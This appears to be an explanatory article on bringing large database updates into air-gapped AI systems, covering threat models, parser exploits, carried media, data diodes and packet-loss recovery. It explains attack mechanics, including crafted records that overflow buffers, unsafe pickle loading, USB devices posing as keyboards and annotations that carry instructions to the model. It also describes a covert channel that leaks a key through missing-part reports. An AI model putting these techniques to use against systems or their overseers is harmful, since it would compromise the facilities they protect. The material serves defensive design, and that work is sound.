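# Importing large database updates into an isolated AI system: transfer hardware, data checking and human procedures against crafted input

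## Why an isolated AI system needs large updates

An isolated AI system is a computer, or a cluster of computers, that runs a trained model and has no ordinary network connection to the outside. Security engineers call this separation an air gap. Data enters or leaves only when someone carries it on a drive or another storage medium. Organisations accept this inconvenience because it prevents thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) over the internet and makes remote tampering much harder.

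The same gap cuts the model off from new facts. Facts discovered after the system is isolated can reach it only through an update, a batch of outside data that staff bring in to replace or extend a database the model uses. The term does not cover new weights or program code here. An update can run to several terabytes, and it can contain crafted input, which is data that an attacker has made to cause harm when a program reads it. Crafted input can be inside a file that staff have good reason to want.

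### Who builds isolated systems, and against whom

*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Much of its argument is about secrecy, since a company that runs a model in its own cloud can see every question its clients ask.

Isolated AI systems are already on sale. Google offers a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises with no link back to Google. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a hard drive or thumb drive, and verifies it on arrival. Shirodkar (2025), the executive in charge of the product line, announced that Google's Gemini models would run on it. BigBear.ai sells a smaller system, a single device with models stored on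 it that can work fully disconnected at the top-secret level, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* (2026).

The largest customer for isolated AI systems is probably the US military. The War Department's May 2026 announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that will deploy AI on the department's classified networks. These networks connect many machines, so they are isolated only from the public internet. Their contents also change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a fast-tracked migration of every classified AI workload from Anthropic's models to other companies' models.

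How much protection an update needs depends on who might attack it. The most demanding published standard is Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) define SL5 as protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. They describe such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly aim to protect a model close to automating AI research, and they want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it is a target rather than a description of current practice.

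The SL5 network has no external connections, but it still takes in outside data. Thiergart and colleagues compare this data to hardware components because both can carry attacks from earlier in the supply chain. They propose that staff hold and screen all of it, but concede that no current screening method is good enough against the attacker SL5 is meant to stop.

An attacker with those means can target the system through public data, without going near the facility. Laboratories around the world submit sequences to the public DNA databases, and anyone can publish a web page. A team with years to work can place a crafted record in a public collection and wait for the victim's own staff to import it.

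### What a fixed system leaves open

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a data centre designed for this threat and used only for inference, which is running a finished model to answer queries. The design divides the system into strict partitions and joins them with data diodes, hardware links that can carry data in only one direction. The protocols that cross between partitions are formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to behave as specified. RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a centre now. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

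*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026), a set of slides, shows the reasoning behind a design of this kind. Comer and Young aimed to protect an AI data centre from a state attacker, and they started from the losses they wanted to prevent instead of a catalogue of known attacks. They listed the steps the centre must perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and worked out what constraints the remaining parts needed. This led to five decisions: the software is fixed and there is no networking; the equipment is custom-built for its one purpose; physical inputs are restricted; few people work on site; and the service is intermittent and tolerates delay. Comer and Young treat the data centre as a factory, and they see little promise in adding controls to a general-purpose machine.

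Pruning works well against attacks that rely on a connection or an unneeded feature. It helps less when users need current facts, because the data must then keep changing even if nothing else does. If users can wait for answers, the facility can probably also spend days inspecting each delivery. When the software doesn't change, a flaw in the program that reads each update stays until somebody replaces the program, and an attacker who obtains a copy can study it for as long as it remains in service.

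Some designers would send data to the isolated machine continuously. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes a terminal that runs its model locally and receives data by one-way broadcast or through a diode. The lack of a return path makes theft harder, but the incoming data can still be hostile.

### Which data goes stale, and how much of it there is

A connected model can look things up one at a time. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages from company documents or live databases before the model writes its answer. An isolated system cannot send out a request, and its owner would not want it to, because the request would reveal what the users are working on. Nobody can know in advance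 which record a user will need, so the owner has to hold a copy of the entire collection, which is the main reason updates are large.

The best-measured cases are in biology. A program that predicts a protein's shape, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, first searches collections of known sequences for relatives of the protein, because the differences between relatives give clues to how the protein folds. The University of Birmingham, which keeps one shared read-only copy of these collections for its researchers, gives their size as about 630 gigabytes, while the model itself is a 970-megabyte download.

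Those files are a selection from larger catalogues. The January 2026 release from UniProt (2026), the consortium that maintains the main public catalogue of proteins, has 203 million entries in its annotated database and 1.05 billion in UniParc, its archive of protein sequences. Annotation is the text that records what a protein does, which organism it comes from and who showed it. The unreviewed entries, which make up nearly all of the annotated database, take up 49 gigabytes compressed as bare sequence and 150 gigabytes with annotation in the copy of that release held by DDBJ (2026), the Japanese DNA database.

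DNA collections are bigger and grow faster. GenBank, the American collection, held 60.07 trillion bases (letters of DNA) in 6.68 billion records in August 2026, according to NCBI's *GenBank Release 273.0 is Available!* (2026). NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026), a news page, repeats August's headline total for the October release, but the four parts it lists add up to about 65.4 trillion bases and 7.0 billion records, an increase of about 5.3 trillion bases in two months. The new material alone would fill 5.3 terabytes at one byte per base, or about 1.3 terabytes if a program packs each base into two bits. File size also depends on the format. For the April 2024 release, NCBI (2024) gave 5,021 gigabytes for the uncompressed text files and 2,041 gigabytes for the same release in ASN.1, a structured format.

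The size of other kinds of reference data is harder to estimate. Document stores have no standard size because each organisation builds its own. Web snapshots are the largest. Those from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, have in recent years each contained billions of pages and taken up hundreds of terabytes, so an isolated site would import a filtered portion. The public list of known software flaws is a few gigabytes of text at most, but it loses value fastest. A model that checks a network for weaknesses against last year's list will miss the flaws that attackers have most recently learned to use.

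### What it costs to stand still

Importing no updates is the safest choice, and for some purposes it is a serious option. A protein sequence that was right in 2021 is still right. AlphaFold 3's standard database set includes a 2021 release of UniProt and other collections from 2022, and people use it even on machines that could download newer files. A frozen copy lacks some relatives of recently discovered proteins, which may matter a lot for an obscure virus and hardly at all for a well-studied enzyme.

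Annotation goes out of date differently, because curators correct it. The November 2026 statistics from UniProt (2026) cover Swiss-Prot, the small part of the catalogue that experts review by hand. Since the previous release, curators had added 332 sequences, altered 25, and revised the annotation of 506,048 of the 576,073 entries (88%). Many of those revisions may be trivial, and the unreviewed bulk of the catalogue may change at a different rate. Still, a language model that answers questions from an old copy will keep repeating statements that the curators have since withdrawn.

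Importing only the changes would also save little, because when 88% of entries have changed, the list of changes is almost as long as the database. Updates can also remove entries. UniProt (2025) announced a new method of choosing which organisms' protein sets to keep, which would alter both the content and the size of the database, and UniProt's archive marks some 70 million sequences as inactive. A delivery smaller than the last one is therefore not proof of sabotage, although a saboteur might well want to delete entries.

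Importing less often is a natural compromise, but it reduces only some of the risk. Going from twelve deliveries a year to one gives people fewer chances to swap a drive or skip a check. A crafted record in a public database can still arrive in the next delivery, although the longer interval does give other users of the database more time to notice and report it. It therefore makes sense to set the schedule separately for each collection, perhaps importing sequences once a year and records of software flaws every few days.

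### Three harms

An update can take over the machine, corrupt the model's answers, or stop the service. Thiergart and colleagues name confidentiality, integrity and availability as the things SL5 must protect, and a takeover threatens all three. A takeover starts in the parser, the part of a program that turns raw bytes into structured data. If the parser has a suitable flaw, a malformed record can make the computer run the attacker's instructions. The air gap limits what this code can do, but the code can still change answers, wipe the database, or hide stolen material in the system's legitimate output.

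An attacker can corrupt the system's answers without exploiting a software flaw. A correctly formatted record can list a dangerous protein as harmless, or its annotation can contain an instruction to the language model. Even a parser with no bugs will load either record. The two harms therefore need different defences, and a site that has spent its whole budget on hardened software may still get wrong answers.

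Stopping the service is the crudest of the three and likely the easiest. An attacker could do it with a record that sends the indexing program into an endless loop, or with a delivery that replaces a good database with a broken one. A research laboratory would lose a week, but in emergency response, one of the uses RAND recommends, a well-timed outage could achieve the attacker's whole aim.

### An update of four terabytes

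A hypothetical 4-terabyte update for an isolated system that answers biologists' questions would hold one billion records of about 4,000 bytes, each with a protein sequence and a free-text annotation. That number of records is close to UniParc's. Swiss-Prot's sequences average 363 amino acids, so at one byte per letter a typical sequence would take up about 9% of its record, and nearly all the rest would be text. The text is harder to check, because a program can check a sequence against an alphabet of some twenty letters but has no such short rule for telling whether a sentence is true.

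The supplier prepares the files and signs a manifest, which lists each file with its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). The data travels on a carried drive or over a one-way link to a staging area, a group of separate machines where staff hold and examine it. They verify the signature and the hashes, convert the records to a simple format and check them against rules. A test copy of the model then uses the new database for a time. If nothing goes wrong, two authorised people approve the transfer, and the billion records replace the old ones in the live system.

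## How crafted data takes over the program that reads it

A record in the example update is a protein sequence followed by some text. Such a record can take over a computer even though it contains no program and nobody at the site will try to run it. This is possible because a parser's next step depends on the bytes it has just read, and a flaw in the parser can give those bytes far more influence than the programmer intended.

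### A false length

Suppose each record starts with its total size, and the annotation inside has its own length field. The parser reads a total size of 4,000 bytes and reserves a block of memory that large, called a buffer. When it reaches the annotation, it reads the length field and copies that many bytes into the buffer. The two numbers are consistent in an ordinary record, but a crafted record can give the annotation's length as 6,000 and include 6,000 bytes to copy. If the programmer forgot to compare the numbers, the parser writes at least 2,000 bytes into the memory after the buffer.

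When a record is too long for its buffer, the surplus bytes overwrite nearby memory, and often the program just crashes. But that memory can also hold the address to which the processor returns when the current subroutine ends. If the surplus bytes overwrite that address, the processor jumps to one the attacker chose. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes jumps to machine instructions that the attacker put in the record, and to fragments of code already in the program, which the attacker can chain together. The second method works even if the operating system blocks anything stored as data from running.

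Operating systems can also place a guard value near the stored address and stop the program if the value changes. They can shuffle the memory layout at each start so that an attacker doesn't know which address to write. A serious attack today therefore tends to need several flaws, often including one that reveals addresses. An attacker outside an air gap can't watch a first attempt fail and send a better one, so the whole attack has to work from a single delivery, though anyone with a copy of the software can rehearse beforehand.

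Comparing the numbers does not help if the program gets the arithmetic wrong. A computer stores a size in a fixed number of bits, and a total too large to fit can end up stored as a small number. This error, called an integer overflow, occurred in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, when it loaded files in its GGUF format. MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reports that the loader's size calculation overflowed, so it reserved too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. The developers had repaired a similar overflow in the same function in July 2025, described in GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), but their repair had missed some places.

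A false length can also make a program read too far. Ollama, another tool for running models locally, can convert a model's weights to a less precise, more compact form. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), the converter took the number of elements from the file's header without comparing it with the data actually present. It therefore read into neighbouring memory and copied the contents into the new model file. Ollama's developers use Go, which normally prevents this, but here they had called a function that skips the check. The centre published its note without a patch because it could not reach the developers. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes a very similar flaw, fixed in version 0.17.1, that could leak other users' conversations and passwords for other services.

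In the theft that the CERT Coordination Center describes, the attacker then sends the new file to an outside server. An air gap prevents this step, but the leak could still expose one user's work to another inside the facility, or supply the addresses that a later stage of the same attack needs.

### An exploit made of DNA

Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, tested whether a physical DNA sample could take over the computer that analysed it. They planted a flaw in fqzcomp, a program that compresses sequencing files, by making it copy each sequence into a fixed-size buffer. They also switched off the usual protections, which were the guard values, the randomised memory layout and the ban on running data as code. The experiment was therefore about whether an exploit could survive in physical DNA, and it provides little evidence of how exposed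 real laboratories were.

The modified program packed each letter into two bits, so four letters made one byte and DNA could encode any sequence of bytes. The team's first exploit was 94 bytes, or 376 letters, long. The synthesis company could not make it because it was too repetitive, with thirteen Ts in a row at one point. The team cut the second version to 43 bytes, which a bug in their encoder lengthened to 176 letters. Synthesis cost $89. Sequencing machines make random errors and read about half of all strands backwards, and 37.4% of the reads held a working exploit. The program overflowed on the first read it processed, so the attack depended on whether that read held a working exploit. Of the four files the machine produced, only the first gave the team remote control of the computer.

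Ney and colleagues then looked at 13 sequence-analysis programs that biologists use. These relied on risky functions much more often than web servers and similar programs that attackers have tested for years. The team easily found three buffer overflows that made programs crash, but did not turn the crashes into working exploits.

Someone who plants a crafted record in a public database doesn't have to synthesize DNA or contend with a sequencer's random reads. The experiment also suggests that sequences may not be the easiest part of an update to check. All 176 letters were valid DNA, so a check against the alphabet would have passed them. A length limit would have stopped them, but only if the person setting it knew the size of the buffer, which was too small even for that sequencer's normal reads.

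### Files that carry instructions

With some formats, crafted data can take over a program that has no flaw. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding one. The steps can include a call to almost any function on the machine, with arguments from the file. Orca Security, a cloud security company, points out that nothing in the bytes separates safe data from a malicious instruction, and that the call happens before an application could inspect the result. The example update doesn't need pickle, but a supplier might include a ready-made index or a precomputed table to save the customer time, and Python programmers often save such things as pickle files.

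Restricting pickle has proved difficult. PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use, has a loading mode meant to accept only a model's weights, and its documentation treated this mode as safe. In April 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a crafted file could still run commands through it, according to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. Version 2.6.0 fixed this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, dates the next flaw in the same mode to January 2026. This flaw could corrupt memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) lists a mismatch between the number of elements a file declares and the data it holds as one of two causes.

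Servers that run models for many users have had the same problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) reports that vLLM loaded supplied data unsafely, which could crash the server and perhaps run code. The CERT Coordination Center reported that two SGLang components unpickled data from the network without authenticating the sender. An outsider could not reach those components across an air gap, but a file could reach another SGLang flaw, in which the weight loader fell back to unrestricted pickle loading.

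An update does not include weights, so crafted data in it would not usually exploit these flaws. They are still useful evidence because they come from the teams whose software would run in an isolated AI system, and because a database loader could contain the same ordinary mistakes.

The best-known recent flaw in a data format is in Parquet, which stores large tables column by column and would suit a billion records well. A Parquet file can carry a schema, a description of its columns, and one Java module used names in that schema to choose which code to load. Wu (2025), in *CVE-2025-30065*, announced on Apache's behalf that a crafted schema could therefore run an attacker's code in every version up to 1.15.0. Keyi Li of Amazon found the flaw. Its severity score of 10, the maximum, probably overstated the danger. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, found the flaw hard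 to trigger. An attacker could only make the program create certain objects, each from a single piece of text, so the damage depended on what else was installed.

Version 1.15.1 restricted loading to a list of trusted packages. A month later, Wu (2025), in *CVE-2025-46762*, reported that the default list was too permissive and still let malicious classes run. This flaw affected only programs that had deliberately chosen the "specific" or "reflect" reading mode. Apache lists the simpler "generic" mode as unaffected.

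Parquet, PyTorch and llama.cpp each needed another fix in the same place within about a year of the first. A facility that installed the first fix and then froze its software would still have the remaining flaw.

### Files that swell, and files that land in the wrong place

A decompression bomb exploits how well repetitive data compresses. The method in ordinary zip files can shrink such data about a thousandfold, so one crafted gigabyte in the example update could expand to a terabyte and fill the disk, even though the unpacking program is working as designed. The program has to enforce an output limit while it unpacks, because a check afterwards would come too late.

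Even an uncompressed file can exhaust memory if the program reading it reserves whatever amount the header specifies. *Security Advisory* (2026), a May 2026 post on the oss-security mailing list for open-source flaws, includes memory exhaustion among several problems in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers. It rates a missing upper limit on a single number as critical. Memory exhaustion is only a nuisance in a staging area, where staff can restart the machine, but it stops the service on the live system.

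Archive files also store a name for each file they contain, and the name can include a folder. An unpacker joins that name to the destination folder the operator chose. Most operating systems have a symbol meaning "one folder up", and a name with enough of these symbols leads out of the destination and into the rest of the disk. An unpacker that doesn't check for this will overwrite a configuration file, or a program the machine starts every morning, with the attacker's file. Guard values and shuffled memory layouts don't stop this, because it involves no memory error. A link stored in the archive, which makes one folder name stand for another, can have the same effect.

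### One file with two meanings

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, sorts input-handling bugs into two patterns. In the first, a program checks its input less strictly than the rest of its code assumes. In the second, called a parser differential, two components interpret the same input differently. Parser differentials matter a great deal for imports because the program that checks an update is rarely the one that loads it.

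The standard example involves the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An authority reads the name in a request, confirms that the applicant owns it, and signs the certificate. Sassaman and colleagues describe a name made of a bank's or payment company's address, then a zero byte, then a domain the attacker owned. The authority's software read the whole name, which ended in that domain, so the authority signed the certificate. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name and accepted the validly signed certificate as the payment company's, and neither program crashed.

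Repeated fields cause similar confusion. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, describes a certificate that contained several names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first, while Internet Explorer accepted two more and Firefox accepted any name because the last entry was a wildcard. A record in the example update could contain two annotation fields. If the checker examines the first and the loader stores the last, the stored text has not been checked.

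### The input as a program

Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and others developed a general argument from cases like these, which they call language-theoretic security, or LangSec. A flawed parser gives an attacker a set of odd operations, in which one pattern of bytes alters a certain value and another changes which code runs next. Writing an exploit means arranging these operations in a useful order, which is programming. The crafted file is the program, and it runs on what the researchers call a weird machine, meaning the parser in all the states that its designers never planned for. Bratus told Dark Reading that code for handling complex data "is really indistinguishable from a virtual machine".

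If input is a program, a check has to tell harmless programs from harmful ones, and theorists know a good deal about how hard that is. They define a language as the set of all strings that count as valid, and they rank languages by the machinery needed to recognise them:

- A regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory and one pass from left to right. A line of protein letters is an example.
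- A context-free language allows nesting, like brackets within brackets, so the checker needs a stack to keep track of what is still open.
- A context-sensitive language lets a value in one place govern the structure somewhere else. Length fields do this, and most binary file formats have them.
- Above these are languages that can express any computation. PDF is close to this level because a PDF can contain JavaScript. For such languages the question of validity can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however much effort goes into testing.

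As formats grow more complex, comparing two parsers becomes hard before checking a single input does. An algorithm can always decide whether two regular grammars describe the same language, or whether two deterministic context-free grammars, which are unambiguous, do. No general method exists for more complex grammars. A site whose checker and loader both read a complicated format therefore cannot rely on a standard procedure to confirm that the two agree.

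Many parsers silently repair malformed input because programmers followed an old internet maxim to be liberal in what they accept. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) instead recommends defining exactly what is valid and rejecting everything else. It advises programmers to generate the parser from a written grammar and to keep the format regular or at most context-free, without length fields. It also warns that data from a known source still needs checking. A signed record with a false length overflows a buffer just as an unsigned one does. As a stopgap for Ollama, the CERT Coordination Center advised accepting models only from trusted sources, but it named proper bounds checking as the remedy.

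How much of the theory applies to a real import is debatable. The undecidability results concern inputs of unlimited length and grammars in general. A site can cap its records at 10,000 bytes, and its engineers may be able to prove that two particular parsers agree, even though no method works for all pairs. Length fields are also less dangerous in practice than they are ranked, since a programmer who remembers to check one can do so in a single line of code.

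A simple format does not protect a careless program either. The sequencing files in the DNA experiment have four lines per read and almost no structure, and the planted flaw was an unstated limit on read length. The argument for simple formats holds up better as a claim about what a check can guarantee. Staff can write down every rule of a simple format and know that the checker enforces all of them, whereas a pass on a complicated format means only that the checker found nothing wrong. Sassaman and colleagues concede that even a parser proved correct does not make a system unexploitable, because flaws can lie deeper inside it.

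### Every parser the update meets

Many other programs read part of the update before the database loader starts. The table lists them for the example update, carried in on a drive. With a one-way link, network software that receives and reassembles packets replaces the first two rows.

| Program | What it reads | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drive firmware and the computer's device driver | Commands, and the drive's description of itself | A doctored drive poses as a keyboard, or exploits the driver |
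| File-system driver | Partition table, folder entries, file sizes | A false size corrupts memory in the core of the operating system |
| Signature and manifest checker | Certificates, file names, hashes | A flaw triggers before the checker has established who signed anything |
| Virus scanner | Every file, in many formats | A flaw in any one of its format readers |
| Decompressor and archive unpacker | Compressed blocks, stored names | Decompression bombs, names that escape their folder |
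| Table or record reader | Schema, field lengths, text encoding | False lengths, unsafe object loading |
| Format converter and rule checker | Every field of every record | A reading that differs from the loader's |
| Database loader | Converted records | Text that the database treats as a command |
| Sequence index builder | One billion sequences | Overflow while packing letters, endless loops |
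| Tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces a model works on | One billion annotations | Odd characters that exhaust memory or crash it |
| Embedding model and vector database | Tokens, and the lists of numbers computed from them | False counts, a damaged index |
| Log viewer or spreadsheet | The few records that a check has flagged | The program on an inspector's desk opens the most suspicious data of all |

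The programs in the drive and file-system rows deserve more attention than they usually get, because they run as soon as someone plugs in the drive, before any check on the records can begin, and often with the highest privileges on the machine. The later rows cover newer software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counts the embedding model, the vector database, the retrieval step and the software that assembles text for the model as separate points of attack.

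The damage from a takeover depends on which program is taken over. Malicious code running in the live database loader can change answers or destroy data. In the staging area's rule checker, it can report that all one billion records passed, including some that were never examined. Writing every program in-house doesn't remove the problem. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* that people cannot trust even their own code once it receives arbitrary input from the internet. A public protein database is such input, even if it arrives on a drive.

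The size of the update also helps the attacker, because a single record in a billion can trigger a flaw while the rest load normally. Testing a sample shows that the software handles ordinary data, but staff learn almost nothing from it about whether the remaining records include a crafted one.

### Why a virus scanner misses a new exploit

A conventional virus scanner compares files with a list of signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. A new exploit is not on the list. An attacker can also buy the popular scanners and adjust a file until none of them flags it.

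The DNA exploit shows why a longer list would be of limited help. In the sequencing file, the attack was a run of As, Cs, Gs and Ts. The command that took over the computer existed only in memory, after the compression program had packed the letters into bytes, so a scanner would have had to pack them in the same way to recognise it. A false length may give a scanner nothing to recognise, because 6,000 is a valid number and is dangerous only to a program that has reserved 4,000 bytes.

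Sassaman and colleagues argue more generally that an intrusion detector, which watches the data going into a vulnerable program, must interpret that data the same way the program does. Otherwise, an attacker can write input that the detector treats as harmless but that works on the program. For complex formats, this again raises the problem of comparing two parsers. A defender can instead watch the program's behaviour, but Sassaman and colleagues note that attackers can keep the visible behaviour close to normal and carry out the attack between the observed actions.

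Scanning is still worth doing, since it is cheap and catches the ordinary malware that an infected laptop at the supplier might add to a drive. But the scanner is also a target for crafted files, because it is a large collection of parsers, often running with high privileges, and it opens every file that arrives. Its signature list goes out of date within days, so an isolated site has to import updates to the list as well, and the scanner needs a parser to read them.

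## Carried drives and one-way links

Staff can carry an update into the isolated system on a storage medium or send it over a one-way link. Either method gives an attacker an opportunity even before a program reads the update's records.

### Carried media

A USB drive contains a small computer, called a controller, that runs its own software. When someone plugs the drive in, the controller reports what kind of device it is, and the receiving machine loads a matching driver with no independent way to check the report. In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, Gleeson and Donovan built a USB device that acted as a keyboard and typed an attacker's commands. They point out that sites that block other kinds of USB device almost always allow keyboards. A list of approved device identifiers helps only a little because, as Srinivasan and Vasu concede, a hostile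 device can copy an approved device's identifier.

A bare disk is an internal drive without a USB case. Over SATA, the usual connection for hard disks, it can't act as a keyboard. Many solid-state disks plug into the machine's internal bus, where a hostile disk may be able to read and write main memory directly unless staff have configured the machine to restrict its access. Any disk's firmware could also return harmless data on the first reading and crafted data on the second. Staff in the staging area should therefore copy the disk once, disconnect it and run every check on the copy.

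Optical discs and tapes avoid this problem because nearly all the electronics are in the reader, which the site buys and keeps. Crafted data on a disc could still exploit a flaw in the reader's firmware, but the attacker doesn't supply that firmware. Disks and optical discs normally also need a file-system driver. The site can avoid using one if the supplier writes the update as one continuous run of bytes, as is common on tape, and a small program with ordinary privileges reads it.

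A bulk-transfer appliance is a storage server in a shipping case that a company lends to customers with too much data to send over the internet. It usually connects by network cable, which gives the receiving machine a two-way link to the lender's computer and so requires a lot of trust for an update that fits on one disk.

The table uses typical speeds for current equipment. It leaves out the time to write the medium and ship it.

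| Carrier | What the receiving machine must trust | Time to read 4 terabytes | Can it carry data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB solid-state drive | Controller firmware, the controller's report of what it is, USB driver, file system | 1.1 hours at 1 gigabyte per second | Yes |
| Bare hard disk | Disk firmware, disk driver, file system | 4.4 hours at 250 megabytes per second | Yes |
| Write-once optical discs, 40 of 100 gigabytes | The site's own reader and its driver, disc file system | 2.3 days at 20 megabytes per second with one reader | No, if the reader cannot write |
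| Tape | The site's own tape drive and its driver, archive format | 2.8 hours at 400 megabytes per second | Yes |
| Bulk-transfer appliance | A complete outside computer, network driver, file-sharing software | 53 minutes at 10 gigabits per second | Yes |
| Data diode | The site's own network card and driver, network software, receiving program | 8.9 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 53 minutes at 10 | Not over that link |

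A rewritable drive that goes back to the supplier poses the greatest theft risk, because it can carry data out. A four-terabyte drive can hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A site can keep every drive that enters, or connect disks through a write blocker, a device that passes on read commands and refuses write commands. Write-once tape cartridges prevent overwriting but still accept additions, and so do recordable discs until someone closes them.

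NCC Group, which sells a diode, calls transfer by USB drive, DVD or CD slow and error-prone. The complaint about errors is more convincing than the one about speed, because a courier with a hard disk can deliver data faster than a one-gigabit link if the supplier is a couple of hours away. Dave adds in the master's thesis *Air-Gapped Network* that carrying media by hand becomes harder as transfers become more frequent. This matters more for daily lists of software flaws than for a protein database that changes a few times a year.

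### A link with no return fibre

Most fibre-optic network equipment uses two strands of glass, one for each direction. The transceiver at each end has a light source that feeds the outgoing strand and a sensor that reads the incoming one. To make a data diode, engineers connect the sender's light source to the receiver's sensor and leave out the other strand. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report for Australia's defence research organisation, calls the missing cable the essential part of the device. An attacker who controls all the software on the receiving machine still has no light source connected to the sender. Stevens warns that some transceivers are unsuitable because they send and receive through a single strand.

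The missing strand is a problem because a transceiver usually won't transmit until its own sensor detects light. Stevens added a third transceiver just to shine light at the sender. Gleeson and Donovan, who worked at the organisation that runs Australia's OPAL research reactor, advise placing this extra transceiver on the sending side and powering it from there, so that it cannot become a second path. They also had to switch off speed negotiation, which needs a reply from the far end, and a feature of their network switches that shuts down one-way links.

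Copper cable is a poorer choice than fibre for a one-way link because it works only up to 100 megabits per second. Faster standards use every pair of wires in both directions. Modern network cards can also swap the roles of their pins, so visual inspection can't confirm the direction. Gleeson and Donovan could see that the transmitting and receiving circuits inside a fibre transceiver were separate.

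BAE Systems sells a boxed version that works as a one-way repeater, with models for 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits per second. Companion software runs on a server on each side. A buyer needs to check what "diode" means on a given product. Isode, for example, uses the term for its M-Guard appliance, which enforces one-way flow at the level of application messages. Srinivasan and Vasu classify a software diode as only conditionally one-way, because the hardware can still transmit if the software fails.

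### Protocols that expect a reply

Most programs send files over TCP, which requires the two machines to exchange messages to set up a connection (a handshake) and the receiver to acknowledge the data that arrives. Neither step can happen across a diode. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes the usual solution, a pair of proxies. The proxy on the sending side completes the handshake and acknowledges each piece of data in place of the destination, then forwards the contents over the one-way link. A second proxy beyond the diode opens a new TCP connection to the real destination and delivers the contents.

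The sending program therefore receives an acknowledgement for data that may never arrive. The proxies do improve security, because the receiving proxy builds new TCP packets, which stops any attack hidden in the old packet headers. But the contents pass through unchanged, including any false length in a record.

The data usually travels between the proxies by UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP that sends packets without waiting for a reply. UDP doesn't keep packets in order as TCP does, so the software has to. Stevens's prototype sent a short notice with each file's length, destination and serial number, then the file, then a closing notice. Gleeson and Donovan adapted an old file-transfer protocol that already numbered its blocks, and removed the replies.

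Serial numbers show the receiver which items are missing, but a one-way link gives it no way to request them. In Stevens's design, a program on the receiving side lists the missing items, and a person takes the list to the sending side, where another program resends them. Dave proposes an application-level acknowledgement. Either method sends information outward, which matters if the receiver holds secrets. If staff cut the example update into 32,000 numbered parts, malicious code could encode up to 32,000 bits, or 4,000 bytes, in its choice of which parts to report missing. That is far too little for a model's weights but plenty for a password or an encryption key. A cautious site would instead have the supplier repeat the whole transmission on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything was missing.

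Stevens also suggested copying a database once and then sending only the changes, arguing that whole databases were too large to send regularly. At 10 gigabits per second, 4 terabytes is no longer too large. Sending full copies also means that the next transfer replaces any data lost in the last one, whereas a lost change stays missing until someone notices.

### Making up for lost packets

The example update is 32 trillion bits. Ignoring the small overhead of packet headers, sending it takes 32,000 seconds (8.9 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or 53 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 8,000 bytes per packet, the update fills 500 million packets, each holding two records. If the link loses one packet in a million, a single pass loses about 500 packets, leaving up to 1,000 records missing or damaged, and has effectively no chance of arriving complete.

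Sending everything twice makes a gap much less likely. If losses are independent, the probability of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a million squared, or 10⁻¹². Across 500 million packets, the chance of any gap is 0.05%. The transfer takes twice as long, 17.8 hours on the slower link.

On paper, an erasure code that adds 2% extra data protects an update far better than sending everything twice, which adds 100%. The sender takes a block of, say, 100 packets and computes a few repair packets from them. With an ideal code, any 100 packets from the enlarged block are enough to rebuild the original 100, so it doesn't matter which ones are lost. With two repair packets per block, a block fails only if it loses three or more of its 102 packets. At the same loss rate, the probability of that is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ per block. The update has five million blocks, so the chance of a gap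 is about one in a million.

Both calculations assume that losses are independent. In practice they come in bursts, and the code just described cannot recover a block that loses three packets in a burst. A burst can also destroy both copies of a packet if they are sent back to back. The sender therefore has to leave a long interval between copies or use interleaving, which places neighbouring packets in different blocks.

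### A diode for $70

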